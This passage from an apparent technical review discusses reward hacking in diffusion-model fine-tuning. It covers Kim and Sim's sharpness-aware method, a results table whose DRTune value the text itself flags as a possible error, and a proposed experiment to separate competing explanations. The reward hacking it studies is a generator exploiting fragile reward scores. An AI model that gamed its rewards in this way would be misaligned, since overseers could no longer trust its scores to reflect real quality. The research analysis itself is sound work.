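Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack that training carries out by accident, the same suspicion that Nichol and colleagues had about CLIP guidance in GLIDE. Their measure of sharpness is the largest fall in reward that a small change to the image can cause:

sharpness = r(x) − min r(x + δ), over all changes δ shorter than ρ

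One step of length ρ against the gradient approximates the minimum. If a reward of 0.33 falls to 0.28 after this step, the sharpness is 0.05, and the high score probably depends on a fragile detail.

While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, Kim and Sim tracked sharpness alongside two other preference scores. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. Their explanation predicts this, but it is weak evidence of causation. Sharpness and the scores would also be negatively correlated if training steadily increased sharpness while steadily damaging the pictures in some other way.

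Unlike adversarial training of CLIP encoders, their remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. At each training step, it slightly changes both the picture and the generator's weights in directions that lower the reward. It then updates the original weights to raise the reward measured after those changes, so the generator gains little by producing pictures whose high scores disappear under a tiny change.

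In the three-picture example, suppose a small change lowers the third reward from 0.33 to 0.28 and the other two by 0.005. The worst-case rewards are then 0.295, 0.305 and 0.28. With a KL penalty of weight 0.01, the probabilities become 0.36, 0.64 and 0.001, so the third picture is rarer than in the original model. Without a penalty, the model would still end up producing only one picture, but it would be the second instead of the third.

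Kim and Sim added the remedy to four training methods that backpropagate through the reward, with HPSv2 as the reward each time. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 test prompts:

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV, sharpness-aware | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
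| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, sharpness-aware | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, sharpness-aware | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
| DRTune, sharpness-aware | 35.57 | 21.92 | 1.452 |

The paper's text gives DRTune's last ImageReward value as 0.903, which is also ReFL's value in the table, so the 1.452 may be an error.

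Because every score rose, including the training reward, it is unclear why the remedy helped. Without it, AlignProp had raised HPSv2.1 by little more than a point, so much of AlignProp's gain with the remedy may come from faster learning rather than from avoiding false rewards. Comparing models at the same HPSv2.1 score would separate these explanations. On the stronger Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary training slightly lowered PickScore on these prompts, from 22.40 to 22.37 with ReFL and 22.33 with DRTune. The sharpness-aware versions both reached 22.41, essentially the original value.

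Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. They preferred the sharpness-aware versions in 57% to 65% of comparisons for appearance and in 57% to 68% for fit with the text. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for firm conclusions.

The best reported size for the image change was ρ = 0.01. If this is the length of the change over a whole 512 × 512 picture, as the formula implies, each colour value changes by only about 0.00001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1/700 of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. It is hard to see how such a small change could filter out many false rewards, although changing only the image and not the weights reportedly helps. The additional gradient calculations should roughly double the work in each training step.

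### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible. A sharp reward is one kind of deficient reward, so Kim and Sim's account is a more specific version of Clark and colleagues'. The loss of variety that Jena and colleagues describe occurs with any reward. The sampling errors affect guidance but not fine-tuning, and would remain even with a perfect reward. The main disagreement is about which problem causes most of the bad images in practice.

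One experiment could largely settle this for CLIP. A researcher would draw perhaps 10,000 pictures per prompt from an unmodified model, score them with CLIP and resample them in proportion to exp(λ·r), which approximates the exact target without a gradient or any change to the model. The researcher would then guide one copy of the model and fine-tune another until their pictures had the same average CLIP score. People would rate individual pictures for quality and groups for variety.

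If the resampled pictures looked as bad as the others, that would suggest a deficient reward, because CLIP would be giving high scores to bad pictures that the model draws anyway. If only the guided pictures looked bad, the likely cause would be the approximation in guidance, and damping should help. If the guided and fine-tuned pictures both looked bad and a tiny change made their CLIP scores fall sharply, sharpness would be the better explanation. The test works only at moderate strengths, because at a high λ nearly all the weight would fall on a handful of the 10,000 pictures.

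Researchers tested most of the remedies with rewards other than CLIP similarity. Jena and colleagues used PickScore and HPSv2, and Kim and Sim used HPSv2. Dandapanthula and Boffi used brightness, blueness, ImageReward and a vision-language model. Two groups did use CLIP as a reward. Ba and colleagues used it in a training run, which supports early stopping, and in a method with four rewards, which eventually discarded CLIP. Shekhar and Zhang used CLIPScore in *ROCM*, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

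PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so remedies that work for them may well work for CLIP too, though the penalty weights and step sizes would need retuning. All of these experiments raised a score, so they don't show whether the remedies work when training lowers CLIP similarity to an unwanted concept.
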